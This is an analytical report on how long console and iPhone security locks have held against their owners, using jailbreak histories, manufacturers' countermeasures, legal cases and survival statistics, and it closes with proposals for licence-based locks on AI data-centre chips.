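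Money matters more for the older phones. iOS 26.0 was released with the DarkSword kernel flaws that eventually opened it. Surveillance companies had the exploit by November 2025, but owners had to wait until August 2026. Apple says the exploit chains used by government spyware cost millions of dollars. A hobbyist who publishes a comparable flaw gives up a large sum, and a company that buys one loses its investment as soon as Apple learns of it. Even a researcher who would never sell to spies can report the flaw to Apple for a reward, which delays publication just as Sony's bounties do.

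High prices and hardening overlap as explanations, though. Exploits cost so much partly because Apple's protections make them scarce, and each new layer forces an attacker to find or buy another flaw. Apple says it designed Memory Integrity Enforcement to make spyware much more expensive to develop and maintain. Jailbreakers were not the stated target, but they have far less money than the customers of spyware companies, so the rising cost affects them first.

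Fading interest in jailbreaking is harder to measure. People downloaded evasi0n more than seven million times in its first four days in 2013. According to the iDownloadBlog essay, new add-ons for jailbroken phones had dropped from several a week to about one a week by the time of iOS 18. In the most popular comment under MacRumors' report on Dopamine 3.0, a reader asks whether people are still jailbreaking. This is an anecdote, but readers of a site for Apple enthusiasts might be expected to know.

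Apple gave owners fewer reasons to jailbreak their iPhones by adding features that jailbreakers had offered years earlier: a control panel for common settings in iOS 7, other companies' keyboards in iOS 8, home-screen widgets in iOS 14 and free placement of icons in iOS 18. Since 2015 it has also let anyone with a free account install apps they have compiled themselves, within limits. This fits Steil's argument about OtherOS on the PlayStation 3.

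But interest probably fell in part because jailbreaks became scarce. The essay describes owners who lost a jailbreak when they had to restore their phone, couldn't get it back on the newer software, and gave up. As the audience shrank, add-on developers left, which made a jailbreak less useful. Fading interest also can't explain the difficulties of professional attackers, who are as keen as ever to get into new iPhones. Elcomsoft has paying customers for an iPhone 17 exploit but didn't have one in April 2026.

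Hardening therefore looks like the main reason recent iPhones have stayed locked against their owners. The high prices paid for flaws mostly explain why a flaw takes so long to become public after someone finds it. Declining interest added to both effects, because fewer people were left to work on the flaws that did become public.

Owners of many Android phones do not need to break a lock, because the maker lets them unlock the loader through an official procedure and then replace the whole operating system. These phones therefore cannot show how long a lock holds against its owner. Unlocking normally erases the phone, which stops a thief from using it to read the owner's data. This means a maker can protect owners from thieves without shutting the owners out, though not every Android maker allows unlocking. Almost all Android phones have also let people install apps from outside the official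 store, but Google planned to restrict this from September 2026, starting with Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand.

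## What happened after a break?

Makers have seldom regained control of a device once its owner had broken the lock. Their responses mostly protected devices they sold or updated afterwards, or made jailbroken devices less useful. Most owners never jailbroke their devices. In the available counts, about 1% to 10% of owners did, but all of these counts have weaknesses.

### Software patches

A patch can repair any software flaw outside the boot ROM. The maker then regains full control of the devices that install the patch, until someone finds another flaw, while devices that don't install it remain vulnerable.

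Nintendo patched the Switch 2 on 10 November 2026, 19 days after Hajhamid announced his jailbreak. That was slower than before, if Notebookcheck correctly reported in July that Nintendo had fixed earlier exploits within hours of discovery.

Owners can keep a jailbreak by refusing updates, so makers try to penalize refusal. In 2010 Sony let PlayStation 3 owners keep Linux only if they gave up the console's online features. Automatic updates are gentler and probably more effective, because they also reach people who have never thought about whether to update. For example, Apple released iOS 18.7.7 on 24 March 2026, and on 1 April it offered the update to more devices so that phones with automatic updates turned on would be protected from the DarkSword spyware exploit (Apple, *About the security content of iOS 18.7.7 and iPadOS 18.7.7*, 2026). In May hobbyists announced a jailbreak that used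 the same kernel flaws as DarkSword, but it worked only up to iOS 18.7.1 and so couldn't be used on phones that had updated themselves in April.

Patching worked badly on the Wii. Bushing and colleagues counted nine Nintendo updates in three years, only one of which added a real feature. Presumably most of the others were meant to stop homebrew. The hackers' timeline for those years lists a series of new exploits, including a version of an older one adapted to Nintendo's 4.2 update.

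### Rollback protection

Microsoft put a row of fuses in the Xbox 360's processor to stop owners from undoing a patch. An important update burns one more fuse, and the console then won't start software marked for fewer burned fuses. Neither the owner nor Microsoft can reverse the change.

Nobody found a way to restore a burned fuse. Hackers instead attacked the code that interpreted the fuses, first with the timing attack and then through the leftover factory start-up mode. Microsoft closed that mode in August 2009 on consoles that installed its update. The fuses therefore gave Microsoft control over up-to-date consoles for about two years, and then for roughly two more until the glitching method of 2011.

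Apple also blocks the installation of old software, but does so through its servers. Before an iPhone installs a version of iOS, it sends Apple a request containing its chip's identity number. Apple returns a signature valid only for that phone, and the phone won't install the software without it. When Apple wants to retire a version, it stops signing it, usually within weeks of releasing the next one.

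Starting with the iPhone 3GS in June 2009, a phone had to get Apple's approval for each software version it installed. Hobbyists soon found that a phone always sent the same request for the same version, so an owner who had saved Apple's old answer could reuse it. Jay Freeman, who ran Cydia, an unofficial app shop that most jailbreaks installed, began storing these answers for owners that year. With iOS 5 in October 2011, Apple added a random number to each request, which made most saved answers useless.

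This gives Apple almost complete control over which iOS versions people can install, but refusing to approve an old version has no effect on phones already running it. Dopamine 3.0 therefore worked for iPhone 11 owners who had stayed on iOS 26.0.1 but not for those who had updated.

### Hardware revisions

Nintendo began fixing new Switches within months of the April 2018 boot ROM disclosures. It did not need a new chip because the existing Nvidia chip had spare fuses that could hold small corrections to the boot ROM.

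Nintendo had sold just under 20 million Switches by the end of June 2018 and has sold more than 150 million in all. Units with the original flaw therefore make up about 13% of the total, plus any older stock sold later. This was a good result for Nintendo, although owners of those 20 million consoles can still jailbreak them.

The revision also didn't end attacks on the newer units. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Public voice and principal salesperson for notorious videogame piracy group sentenced* (2022), the group Team Xecuter kept releasing devices to defeat console makers' new security features. For the later Switches, it sold a chip that owners had to solder inside the console. The method for earlier units had been free, but the chip cost money and soldering it could ruin the console.

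### Exclusion from online services

A maker that can't fix a console's broken lock can still block the console from its online services. Those services run on the maker's own computers, which the console's owner can't alter, so jailbreaking the console doesn't weaken the maker's control over them.

In November 2009, as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* went on sale, Microsoft permanently banned many Xbox 360s from its online service, Xbox Live, targeting consoles modified to play copied discs. Under the terms of service quoted by EFF, an American digital-rights group, Microsoft could send data to a connected console to look for unauthorised modifications and had sole discretion over how to respond. It had issued a public warning a year earlier, according to The Register's *Microsoft boots modders off Xbox Live* (2009). TechRadar's *Microsoft bans modified Xbox users from playing* describes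 another round of bans, when the service had 14 million members.

Nobody outside Microsoft knows how many consoles it barred in 2009. The company said only that it had acted against "a small percentage" of the consoles used by more than 20 million members. GameSpot's *Xbox Live purged of up to 1 million users* traces the most quoted figure, 1 million, to an estimate by the magazine InformationWeek. Microsoft rejected that figure, according to EFF. A figure of 600,000 also circulated online. The Register thought it reasonable because it is 3% of 20 million, a small percentage, but this shows only that the figure is consistent with Microsoft's statement. GamesBeat's *Microsoft boots lots of Xbox 360 “modders” from Xbox Live* considered the whole range from 600,000 to 1 million rather high.

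The ban gave Microsoft no control over the console itself. Advanced Television's *Xbox pirates 'must buy new box'* (2009) reported that owners needed a new machine to play online but could still use the old one offline, and Game Developer added that copied discs would still run on it. Many owners tried to sell their banned consoles. GameSpot reported 74 modified and banned consoles for sale on the San Francisco pages of the classified-ads site Craigslist. Because the ban applied to the machine, a careless buyer would have got a console that could never go online.

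### Remote disabling

Nintendo claimed a stronger power in May 2025, shortly before it launched the Switch 2. Under its new user agreement, quoted by Game File, Nintendo may make a console "permanently unusable in whole or in part" if the owner breaks the agreement's restrictions. Fortune (2025) took this to cover any console that contains pirated games or modifications. But the quoted restrictions concern tampering with "Nintendo Account Services", so they may not cover someone who runs homebrew offline.

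The wording also varies by country, and Android Authority found the British version less severe. TechRadar suggests that making a console unusable "in part" might just mean blocking its online features, which Nintendo did soon after launch. In June 2025, owners who had used the MIG Switch, a cartridge that can hold copied games, reported that their Switch 2s could no longer use Nintendo's online services. The consoles still ran games offline.

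Disabling a whole console would be a crude way to restore control, because nobody could then use it at all. An owner who stays offline won't receive the command to disable it, and one who controls enough of the system might block it. Nintendo would also need to be sure of its evidence, because a mistake would destroy a paying customer's property.

Hackers have also written code that can permanently disable a console. Bathgate, in *Nintendo hacker forced to pay company 25-30% of earnings for life*, reports that SX OS, the software Team Xecuter sold for playing pirated Switch games, could do this to buyers who broke its licence terms. Owners who jailbroke their consoles to escape Nintendo's control had accepted control by a less accountable company.

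### Bug bounties

A bounty pays the finder of a flaw to tell the maker first and the public later, if at all. This gives the maker a chance to finish a patch before anyone can use the exploit. The bounty alone restores no control, because the flaw stays open until the maker patches it. In a typical case, Sony paid Andy Nguyen $10,000 for a PlayStation 4 kernel flaw, and up-to-date consoles were safe from it by the time he published it.

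Apple pays far more, and in October 2025 it raised its top reward to $2 million for attacks as sophisticated as those of commercial spyware. A hobbyist who gives away a jailbreak earns nothing comparable, and according to the iDownloadBlog essay on the end of jailbreaking, writing add-ons no longer provides a living either.

Bounties only work on people who expect to be paid. Jordy no longer had that reason to hold back once HackerOne had refused to pay him for his PlayStation 5 flaws. Another hacker had found Nguyen's flaw earlier but kept it to himself instead of reporting it for a bounty.

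### Lawsuits and prosecutions

Sony sued George Hotz in January 2011, days after he published the PlayStation 3's secret key. It accused him of breaking federal and Californian computer-crime laws and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 American law that bans getting around copy protection. According to JOLT Digest's *Sony Computer Entm't Am. v. Hotz*, Sony also claimed trespass and breach of contract. It won a subpoena that gave it the internet addresses of people who had visited Hotz's site.

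The court ordered Hotz to take his postings down while the case went on, but it never decided whether he had broken the law. On 31 March, the two sides agreed to settle, while his objection that a Californian court had no jurisdiction over him was still pending. PlayStation Blog's *Settlement in George Hotz Case* (2011) carries their joint statement, in which Hotz denies any wrongdoing and accepts a permanent injunction. Graft's *Sony, Hotz Settle PS3 Hacking Lawsuit* (2011) reports that Sony also dropped its action against fail0verflow.

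The settlement permanently bars Hotz from reverse engineering any Sony product, according to eWeek's *Sony, GeoHot Settles PS3 Hacking Lawsuit*. JOLT Digest reports EFF's objection that the terms also stop him from sharing information he obtained lawfully. The settlement did not make the PlayStation 3 secure again, because other sites had already copied the key and every console sold still accepted software signed with it. Sony's lawsuit may have discouraged other hackers, but it also provoked the hacker collective Anonymous into attacking the company's servers.

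American prosecutors treated Team Xecuter much more severely, because it was a business. The U.S. Department of Justice describes more than a dozen members around the world, including developers, website designers, manufacturers and resellers. Some of their devices came with pirated games already installed. The indictment named Max Louarn, Yuanning Chen and Gary Bowser, whom the department's *Two Members of Notorious Videogame Piracy Group “Team Xecuter” in Custody* calls leaders of the group.

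Bowser, a Canadian, ran the websites and answered customers' questions. Police arrested him in September 2020, and the Dominican Republic, where he lived, deported him. He pleaded guilty to two felonies in October 2021. In February 2022 a judge in Seattle sentenced him to 40 months in prison, and he agreed to pay Nintendo $4.5 million in restitution. Engadget's *Bowser sentenced to 40-month prison sentence for video game crimes* reports that he had also settled Nintendo's separate civil suit for $10 million. Prosecutors estimated the industry's losses at more than $65 million. Such estimates depend heavily on how many pirates would otherwise have bought the games.

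Gary Bowser was released early for good behaviour, according to Dark Reading's *Gary Bowser, Former Nintendo Hacker, Released From Prison* (2023). By then he had paid $175 of the $14.5 million he owed Nintendo, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Switch hacker Gary Bowser released from jail, will pay Nintendo 25-30% income*. Nintendo can take at most 25% to 30% of his gross monthly income. Even at 30%, he would need to earn more than $48 million to clear the debt.

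Bowser was the only one of the three whom an American court had convicted, and Dark Reading describes him as a lesser figure than the other two. PC Gamer's *Bowser released from federal prison but has to pay Nintendo* reports that police arrested Louarn in Tanzania but that he avoided extradition, and Bathgate says that Chen remained unaccounted for. So the United States imprisoned Bowser, the salesman, but could not reach most of the people who could design such a chip. Hobbyists later published designs for a cheaper chip that does the same job.

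### What American owners may do

Both cases concerned people who supplied a method of breaking a lock. The main American rule for owners who use such a method is section 1201 of the DMCA, which generally bans getting around a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. The software on a phone or console is itself a copyrighted work, so the ban can apply even to someone who never copies a game.

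Every three years the Librarian of Congress may grant exemptions, on the advice of the head of the U.S. Copyright Office. According to the Federal Register (2024), supporters of an exemption must show that the ban is more likely than not to hinder lawful uses of a particular class of works over the next three years.

Phones have had a jailbreaking exemption since 2010. By 2018 it also covered tablets, smart TVs and voice assistants, as infoDOCKET's *U.S. Copyright Office* (2018) shows. The Librarian of Congress added routers in 2021 and renewed the whole exemption in October 2024; the law firm Finnegan lists the devices it covers. Owners may jailbreak any of these devices to run lawfully obtained software or to remove software.

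Game consoles are not on that list. They are exempt only for repair, and that exemption leaves out consoles without an optical drive. In 2012 the Copyright Office turned down a request to treat consoles like phones, largely because it accepted that console jailbreaks were closely tied to piracy. A related permission, which let players with physical disabilities bypass a game's protections to use other controllers, has since lapsed after nobody petitioned to renew it in 2023.

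The present exemptions run until October 2027. On 28 October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office announced that it intends to recommend renewing all but one of them for another three years (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*). The one left out, for repairing medical devices, met serious opposition and needs a full review. Phone jailbreaking therefore looks set to remain exempt until 2030. The Office is also considering proposals for new exemptions, and comments are due between December 2026 and March 2027.

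However, an exemption offers limited protection. It lifts the ban on opening one's own device, but another part of section 1201 bans trafficking in the tools, which is one of the crimes Bowser admitted. It also doesn't require Apple to make jailbreaking possible or Microsoft to let a modified machine online. Americans had a clear right to jailbreak an iPhone even while Apple made it nearly impossible. Switch owners had no such right, although they had an easy method.

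### How many owners jailbroke?

No neutral body has counted jailbroken devices. The figures below come from people with something to gain, or from guesses.

| Device and year | Count | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone and iPod touch, 2009 | About 4 million devices with Cydia | 40 million sold | 10% |
| Xbox 360, 2009 | 600,000 to 1 million banned consoles | 20 million Xbox Live members | 3% to 5% |
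| Wii, 2010 | 1 million Homebrew Channel users | 73 million sold | 1.4% |
| iPhone, iPad and iPod touch, 2013 | 7 million evasi0n downloads in four days | About 500 million sold | 1.4% |

The 10% comes from Freeman, who counted the ID numbers of devices that contacted Cydia's servers. This method is sound, and better than a survey, but it includes devices whose owners had since removed the jailbreak or stopped using the phone. Freeman also earned a commission on what people sold through Cydia, so a large audience was good for his business.

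The Xbox figures are less reliable, since Microsoft rejected the higher one and nobody has taken responsibility for the lower one. They also mostly count people who had not jailbroken their consoles in the sense used for the other rows, because a modified disc drive played copied games but ran no homebrew. The true number of modified consoles was probably higher than the number of bans, because Microsoft could detect only those that went online. But the bans amount to between 2% and a little over 3% of the more than 30 million Xbox 360s Microsoft had sold by then.

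The Wii count is from bushing and colleagues, who had helped create the Homebrew Channel, a menu for starting unofficial programs. They don't explain how they counted, and a high total reflected well on their own work. Their figure leaves out people whose only modification was a chip for playing copied discs, so it is a better measure of interest in homebrew than of piracy.

The evasi0n figure covers only four days, and the final total must have been higher. But not every download led to a jailbroken phone, and some people download a tool twice. Many of the 500 million devices Apple had sold were no longer in use, or were too old or too new for evasi0n, so the share among owners who could use it was well above 1.4%.

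Jailbreaking has declined since then. Freeman stopped taking purchases through Cydia in December 2018 and said it was losing him money. Newer counts come mainly from companies that sell phone security to employers, which usually find that well under 1% of the iPhones they monitor are jailbroken. These counts may be too low, because they cover work phones, whose users may lose their jobs or at least their email for jailbreaking, and because some jailbreaks hide from the monitoring software. The companies also have a commercial reason to present jailbreaking as dangerous, though not necessarily as common. A decline is still believable, because most iPhones in use have had no jailbreak available.

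### What kept the numbers down?

The simplest limit is the work involved. The owner of an early Switch needs only a bent paperclip to put the console into its faulty recovery mode and a cable to connect it to a computer. The owner doesn't have to open the case, and the console can usually restart normally if something goes wrong. On a later Switch or an Xbox 360, the owner has to take the machine apart and solder fine wires to circuit-board contacts, some smaller than a grain of rice. A slip can destroy a console worth several hundred dollars.

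Owners who can't solder can pay someone else to do it. Digital Trends reported in 2009 that some electronics shops openly modified Xbox consoles for about $100. That is roughly the price of two new games, so an owner who meant to play copies would soon recover the fee. Difficult electrical work therefore limits uptake less than it seems to, as long as shops and chip sellers can operate. That makes prosecuting sellers more useful to console makers than one would guess from Bowser's unpaid debt, even though it doesn't repair any consoles.

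The need for old software is a harder limit, because no shop can supply it for a device that has already updated. Notebookcheck quotes Gezine's estimate that 99% of people could not use the first Switch 2 exploit even if someone found a kernel flaw to go with it, because the exploit required the newest software. That figure is a guess, but most people do install updates, and by the time a jailbreak is public they have usually installed the update that blocks it. iPhone owners who had to restore their phones lost their jailbreaks in the same way.

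Many console owners also had more to lose than to gain from using a break. Xbox 360 owners who played copied games gave up online play, which was much of the reason to own a game like *Modern Warfare 2*. Some people kept two consoles, but the second console cost more than they saved unless they copied a great many games. The iPhone of 2009 had no equivalent penalty. A jailbroken phone still made calls, ran apps from the App Store and reached the whole internet, and the jailbreak was free and took minutes. That iPhone also has the highest share in the table.

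The iPhone owners of 2009 also wanted things that Apple didn't yet offer, such as recording video on the older models or using the phone on another network. Apple later supplied most of what they wanted, and Microsoft opened the Xbox One to hobbyists' own apps. Four rough counts aren't enough to tell how much of the difference between 10% and 1.4% came from penalties and how much from official alternatives. But wherever a jailbreak was hard to install, made the owner lose a service or offered little that the maker didn't, only a small minority of owners are known to have used one.

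## How long do locks last when all the cases are counted?

Four of the seven consoles for which Steil gives a time were broken within six months of going on sale. For the six major consoles launched since 2013, the median time from launch to the first public kernel exploit was 28 months. About half of the boot ROMs sold since 2013 seem likely to last more than ten years, but that estimate is based on only four breaks, and counting one of them differently can change the median by years.

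### The lifetimes side by side

The table gives months from first sale. A plus sign means nobody was known to have broken the lock by December 2026, so the figure is a minimum. Steil's "first hack" is a looser measure than the two clocks beside it.

| Device | First sold | First hack (Steil) | Public kernel control | Boot ROM break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wii | 2006 | 1 | – | – |
| PSP | 2004 | 2 | – | – |
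| Xbox | 2001 | 4 | – | – |
| Nintendo DS | 2004 | 6 | – | – |
| GameCube | 2001 | 12 | – | – |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | 12 | 15 | – |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | About 48 | 45 | – |
| Xbox One | 2013 | – | 127, apps only | 148 |
| PlayStation 4 | 2013 | – | 28 | 156+ |
| Switch | 2017 | – | 13 | 13 |
| Xbox Series X and S | 2020 | – | 44, apps only | 72+ |
| PlayStation 5 | 2020 | – | 22 | 72+ |
| Switch 2 | 2025 | – | 18+ | 18+ |
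| Apple A7 to A11 | 2013 | – | – | 72 |
| Apple A12 and A13 | 2018 | – | – | 93 |
| Apple A14 and later | 2020 | – | – | 73+ |

The Apple chips are in groups because one flaw opened every chip in the first group and another opened both chips in the second. The first flaw, checkm8, also affected the A5 and A6, which the table omits because Apple sold them before 2013. The kernel column leaves out iPhones because kernel control of a recent iPhone is no longer enough for a jailbreak.

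Steil's seven times are 1, 2, 4, 6, 12, 12 and 48 months, so the median is 6. The longest, for the PlayStation 3, is disputed. *Playstation 3 Hacking* gives four years in its table and about three and a half in the text above it, while bushing and colleagues prefer 12 months. The median is 6 in each case, but the mean drops from 12 months to 7 if bushing and colleagues are right. The doubtful figure for the Wii matters more to the median, which doubles to 12 if the Wii held until bushing described the break on stage, 13 months after launch.

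Steil's list is also incomplete. He doesn't say how long the PlayStation 2's lock held, and one of his readers pointed out that he had left out the Dreamcast, a Sega console that played copied discs without modification. Adding two more quick breaks to the list would lower the median to four months.

### Counting the locks that still hold

In a 2007 table of how long console locks had lasted, Steil wrote "not yet" beside the PlayStation 3. It had been on sale for 13 months, longer than any other console in the table had lasted. Statisticians call this a censored case, because the lock was still unbroken when observation ended and only its minimum lifetime is known. An average of only the broken consoles that year would have left out the PlayStation 3, which went on to last about four times as long as the next longest-lasting console. Leaving out unbroken locks tends to make locks in general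 look weaker, because the ones that last longest are the most likely to be still unbroken.

Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. They often use the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which includes each case for as long as anyone observed it:

S(t) = ∏(1 − d/n)

Here S(t) is the estimated share of locks still unbroken at age t. At each age when a break happened, n is the number of locks known to have reached that age unbroken and d is the number that broke at that age, so 1 − d/n is the share of those locks that got past it. The symbol ∏ means that these shares are multiplied together for all such ages up to t. A lock that is still unbroken today counts towards n up to its present age and never counts towards d.

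The boot ROM clock is the best one to try this on, because five of its nine cases are unbroken.

| Age in months | Event | n | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Switch breaks | 9 | 8/9 | 0.89 |
| 18 | Switch 2 drops out, unbroken | | | 0.89 |
| 72 | A7 to A11 break | 7 | 6/7 | 0.76 |
| 72 to 73 | Xbox Series, PlayStation 5 and A14 drop out, unbroken | | | 0.76 |
| 93 | A12 and A13 break | 3 | 2/3 | 0.51 |
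| 148 | Xbox One breaks | 2 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| 156 | PlayStation 4 drops out, unbroken | | | 0.25 |

By this estimate, 51% of boot ROMs last at least ten years. The median lifetime, the age at which S(t) first falls to one half or below, is 148 months (12 years and 4 months).

Leaving out the five unbroken cases gives lifetimes of 13, 72, 93 and 148 months. The median is then 82.5 months, just under seven years, and only one boot ROM in four lasts ten years. This would also imply that every boot ROM is broken by 148 months, but the PlayStation 4's is already older than that and nobody is known to have broken it.

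But this estimate rests on only nine cases. By 93 months only three remained, so a single break cut the estimated share of surviving locks by a third. Greenwood's formula, the usual way to measure the uncertainty of a Kaplan–Meier estimate, gives a 95% range of roughly 6% to 96% for the share that lasts ten years. That range rules out almost nothing, and the formula is itself unreliable with so few cases.

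On the kernel clock, the one unbroken case, the Switch 2, makes much less difference. The locks on the six consoles since 2013 lasted 13, 18+, 22, 28, 44 and 127 months. S(t) falls to 0.83 at 13 months, 0.63 at 22 and 0.42 at 28, so the median is 28 months, and it stays there if we drop the Switch 2.

### Choices that move the answer

If we counted every Apple chip generation from the A7 to the A19 separately, the boot ROM clock would have 19 cases and a median of 6 years and 9 months. Five of the nine breaks would come from one flaw, checkm8, so the evidence would be weaker than the number of cases implies.

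Grouping the chips also requires judgement. If the checkm8 group starts with the A5 in 2011 instead of the A7 in 2013, its lifetime rises to 102 months. The overall median then drops from more than 12 years to 8.5, because the break now comes after several unbroken locks have left the sample and so has more weight. It is also unclear how to group the A14 and its successors, since the next flaw might affect one of them or all.

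The median also depends on what counts as a break. If we treat the Xbox One's boot ROM as unbroken because Gaasedelen's attack is impractical for ordinary owners, S(t) never drops below 0.51, so there is no median. The median on the kernel clock is less sensitive to such choices. One exploit, Collateral Damage, stopped that clock for both the Xbox One and the Xbox Series consoles, but if we don't count it, the median is still 28 months.

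The Switch 2 counts as unbroken only because its jailbreak did not reach the kernel. Tom's Hardware's *Nintendo's latest Zelda remake already circulating online as a Switch 2 ROM* reports that copies of the game's files were spreading on the day it went on sale, and names the jailbreak as one of the tools used to extract them. Counting the jailbreak as a break at 16 months lowers the median on the kernel clock to about 25 months.

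A lock's measured lifetime also depends on the start date. The A13's lifetime of almost seven years runs from the launch of the iPhone 11 in September 2019. But Apple put the same chip in an iPad it launched two years later, as shown by a list a reader posted under MacRumors' report on usbliter8, so the first buyers of that iPad had an unbroken boot ROM for less than five years.

None of these calculations accounts for how hard people tried to break each lock. A lock that experts have attacked for six years adds as much to n as one they have mostly ignored for six years. Popular devices probably attract more attackers, and certainly attract more people who record what happened and when.

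The Kaplan–Meier method also assumes that today's unbroken locks will be broken at the same rate as older ones were at the same age. Its estimates of how long locks last are too low if newer designs are better, and too high if AI makes flaws easier to find. Most of the lifetimes in the table date from years when hackers did not have AI to help them. Infobae's *Un hacker desbloqueó la Nintendo Switch 2 por primera vez* (2026) reports that Hajhamid, who used Codex to jailbreak the Switch 2, plans to look for flaws in more of the console's system modules next.

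### Flaws that somebody already knows

The time until a lock is publicly broken doesn't show how long people kept the flaw to themselves. The PlayStation 4 flaw that Andy Nguyen published had been kept private for almost two years. Finding a larger sample means looking beyond consoles.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Ablon published by the American research organisation RAND, describes 207 exploits for zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The exploits date from 2002 to 2016 and came from a private research group, which Ablon names BUSBY and calls a proxy for a nation-state. Of these exploits, 55 were for Microsoft's products, 39 for Linux and 14 for Apple's products. Many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so Ablon also used the Kaplan–Meier method. She found an average life expectancy of 6.9 years. A quarter of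 the flaws stayed secret for less than about a year and a half, and another quarter for more than nine and a half years.

RAND's interval runs from the first private discovery of a flaw to its public disclosure, according to Defense Daily. It therefore measures how long a lock can appear to hold after someone has learned how to break it, whereas the public clocks measure a lock's lifetime from when the device goes on sale. The 6.9 years is a mean, which Ablon calculated from an exponential curve. The median of such a curve is about 4.8 years, which is the better figure to compare with the medians above.

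BUSBY had good reason to keep its flaws secret, while most hobbyists eventually want credit or a bounty, so we can't conclude that someone secretly opened every console five years before the public did. Ablon limits her results to similar collections of flaws, and Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* warns that this collection is small and may be unusual. The speed at which skilled people can turn a flaw into an exploit probably does carry over to consoles. BUSBY's developers did it in a month or less in over 70% of cases. If console hackers work at a similar speed, they spend most of a lock's lifetime searching for a flaw or keeping quiet about it.

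Ablon also estimated how often other people find the same flaw. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of the flaws that BUSBY was holding, and over the whole 14 years they found and disclosed 40%. By contrast, several groups had found the Switch's boot ROM flaw within about a year of launch. As Lawfare points out, the RAND figures include only rediscoveries that became public. They would omit a second group that found a flaw and kept it secret, as would a history of console hacking.

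The RAND study is weak evidence against the idea that locks on popular devices are broken sooner. It found that flaws in widely available programs were no more likely to be fixed quickly than others, according to The Intercept (2017). But Ablon says such comparisons lacked statistical significance, probably because she had too little data. The collection also contained only flaws that somebody had already found, so it can't show whether people search popular products harder.

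A later RAND study, *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, shows how leaving out unbroken cases can shorten lifespan estimates. Tierney, Wilson and colleagues collected 233 flaws to estimate how long cyber weapons stay usable. They kept only flaws with a known patch date, which excludes any that nobody had patched yet. The longest-lived of their nine product categories averaged 1,115 days, or about three years, less than half of Ablon's figure. The exclusion probably explains some, but not all, of the gap. Tierney and colleagues also assumed that each flaw began with the last major update before its discovery, although many flaws are older.

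### Are locks lasting longer?

iPhones have come to take longer to jailbreak since 2010, when Steil thought that devices were being hacked more and more quickly, probably because more people had become interested. iPhones are the best test of a trend, because every major version of iOS gives a new measurement of the time to a jailbreak. For iOS versions 1 to 9, the median time to a jailbreak on the newest iPhone was 35 days. For later versions, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the median is 256 days, and three of those versions still haven't been jailbroken on the newest phones.

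Console locks have changed less than the medians suggest. The rise from 6 months to 28 partly reflects a change of definition, because the first figure uses Steil's loose definition of a hack and the second measures the time until a public method gave kernel control. If any unauthorised code counts, the median for the six newer consoles is no more than a year. Measured by kernel control, the Xbox 360 lasted 15 months and the PlayStation 3 lasted 45, and the newer median falls between them. The clearest improvement since 2013 is in how well the locks protect the newest software. The Switch is the only one of the six on which a public method has ever given kernel control of the units and software then on sale.

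No finite record can refute Steil's larger claim that every popular lock eventually falls. If a lock still holds, a defender of the claim can say that it hasn't fallen yet, or that the device wasn't popular enough. Predictions that jailbreaking is over have not held up well either. When Apple announced which iPads would get iPadOS 26, iDownloadBlog wondered whether anyone would ever jailbreak Apple's latest software again. usbliter8 and Dopamine 3.0 came out in 2026, though neither gave owners a jailbreak for the newest release.

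A claim that every lock is broken within a set number of years can be tested against these cases. The Xbox One's boot ROM lasted more than twelve years and the PlayStation 4's has held for more than thirteen, so it is false that every boot ROM is broken within ten. The Xbox One's kernel is the only console kernel that lasted more than five years, and its owners had permission to run homebrew for most of that time. The cases so far are consistent with every console's kernel being broken within eleven years, but only two of the consoles launched since 2013 are old enough to test this.

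## What is known about locks on AI chips?

AI chips already check the maker's signature on their firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip's basic functions, much as an iPhone checks its loader. But their owners can run any AI program on them, and no maker is known to sell an AI chip that a regulator can switch off. There is therefore no record of how long such locks last to compare with the record for consoles and phones. So far there are only designs, a bill that the US Congress may soon pass, and one commercial experiment, in which Nvidia began limiting how fast its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency in 2021. Outsiders had fully removed that limit within 15 months.

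Nearly all designs for locks on AI chips are for chips in data centres, and their designers assume that any owner who tampers will be a company or a state. None of the designs described below is for a personal AI agent.

The early proposals grew out of export controls. The United States restricts sales of its most powerful AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions. In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed building enforcement into the chips themselves. Its report *Secure, Governable Chips* argues that this would let the government target particular users instead of whole countries. In the same month Kulp and colleagues at RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, which looked for technical features that could justify exempting some chips from the controls.

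CNAS cites the iPhone as evidence that much of the technology already exists, since mechanisms on its chip stop people from installing unauthorised apps. But hackers have jailbroken every iPhone generation up to the iPhone 15 on at least some versions of iOS. CNAS accepts that commercial versions of these features aren't normally designed to resist a well-resourced attacker who has physical access to the hardware. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make them strong enough.

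### Licences that expire

The main enforcement tool CNAS proposes is an operating licence. A security module on the chip checks for a licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews from time to time, and blocks the chip if the key has expired. Kulp and colleagues called a similar idea offline licensing. The licence is a signed message for one particular chip, so the chip can check the signature with a public key, just as a phone checks its software.

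A regulator could send an AI chip a command to stop, but the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the command. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls an expiring licence the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. Staying offline protects a Switch 2 from Nintendo's command to disable it, but a licensed AI chip kept offline would stop running when its licence expired.

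The same approach could force owners to install updates. Petrie and colleagues suggest, for example, that a chip might stop working unless it receives new firmware every three months. Most jailbreaks of recent consoles and phones have depended on owners staying on old software, which this rule would allow for a few months at most. But the rule would fail if the exploit also let the owner disable the expiry check, which anyone who gained control of the firmware would presumably try first.

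The quickest lock to introduce needs no new hardware. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), by James Petrie, describes a licence check that chipmakers could add through a firmware update, and estimates that existing chips could support it within a year if they have certain common security features. They would probably need a signature check at start-up and rollback protection, which stops an owner from reinstalling older firmware that has no licence check.

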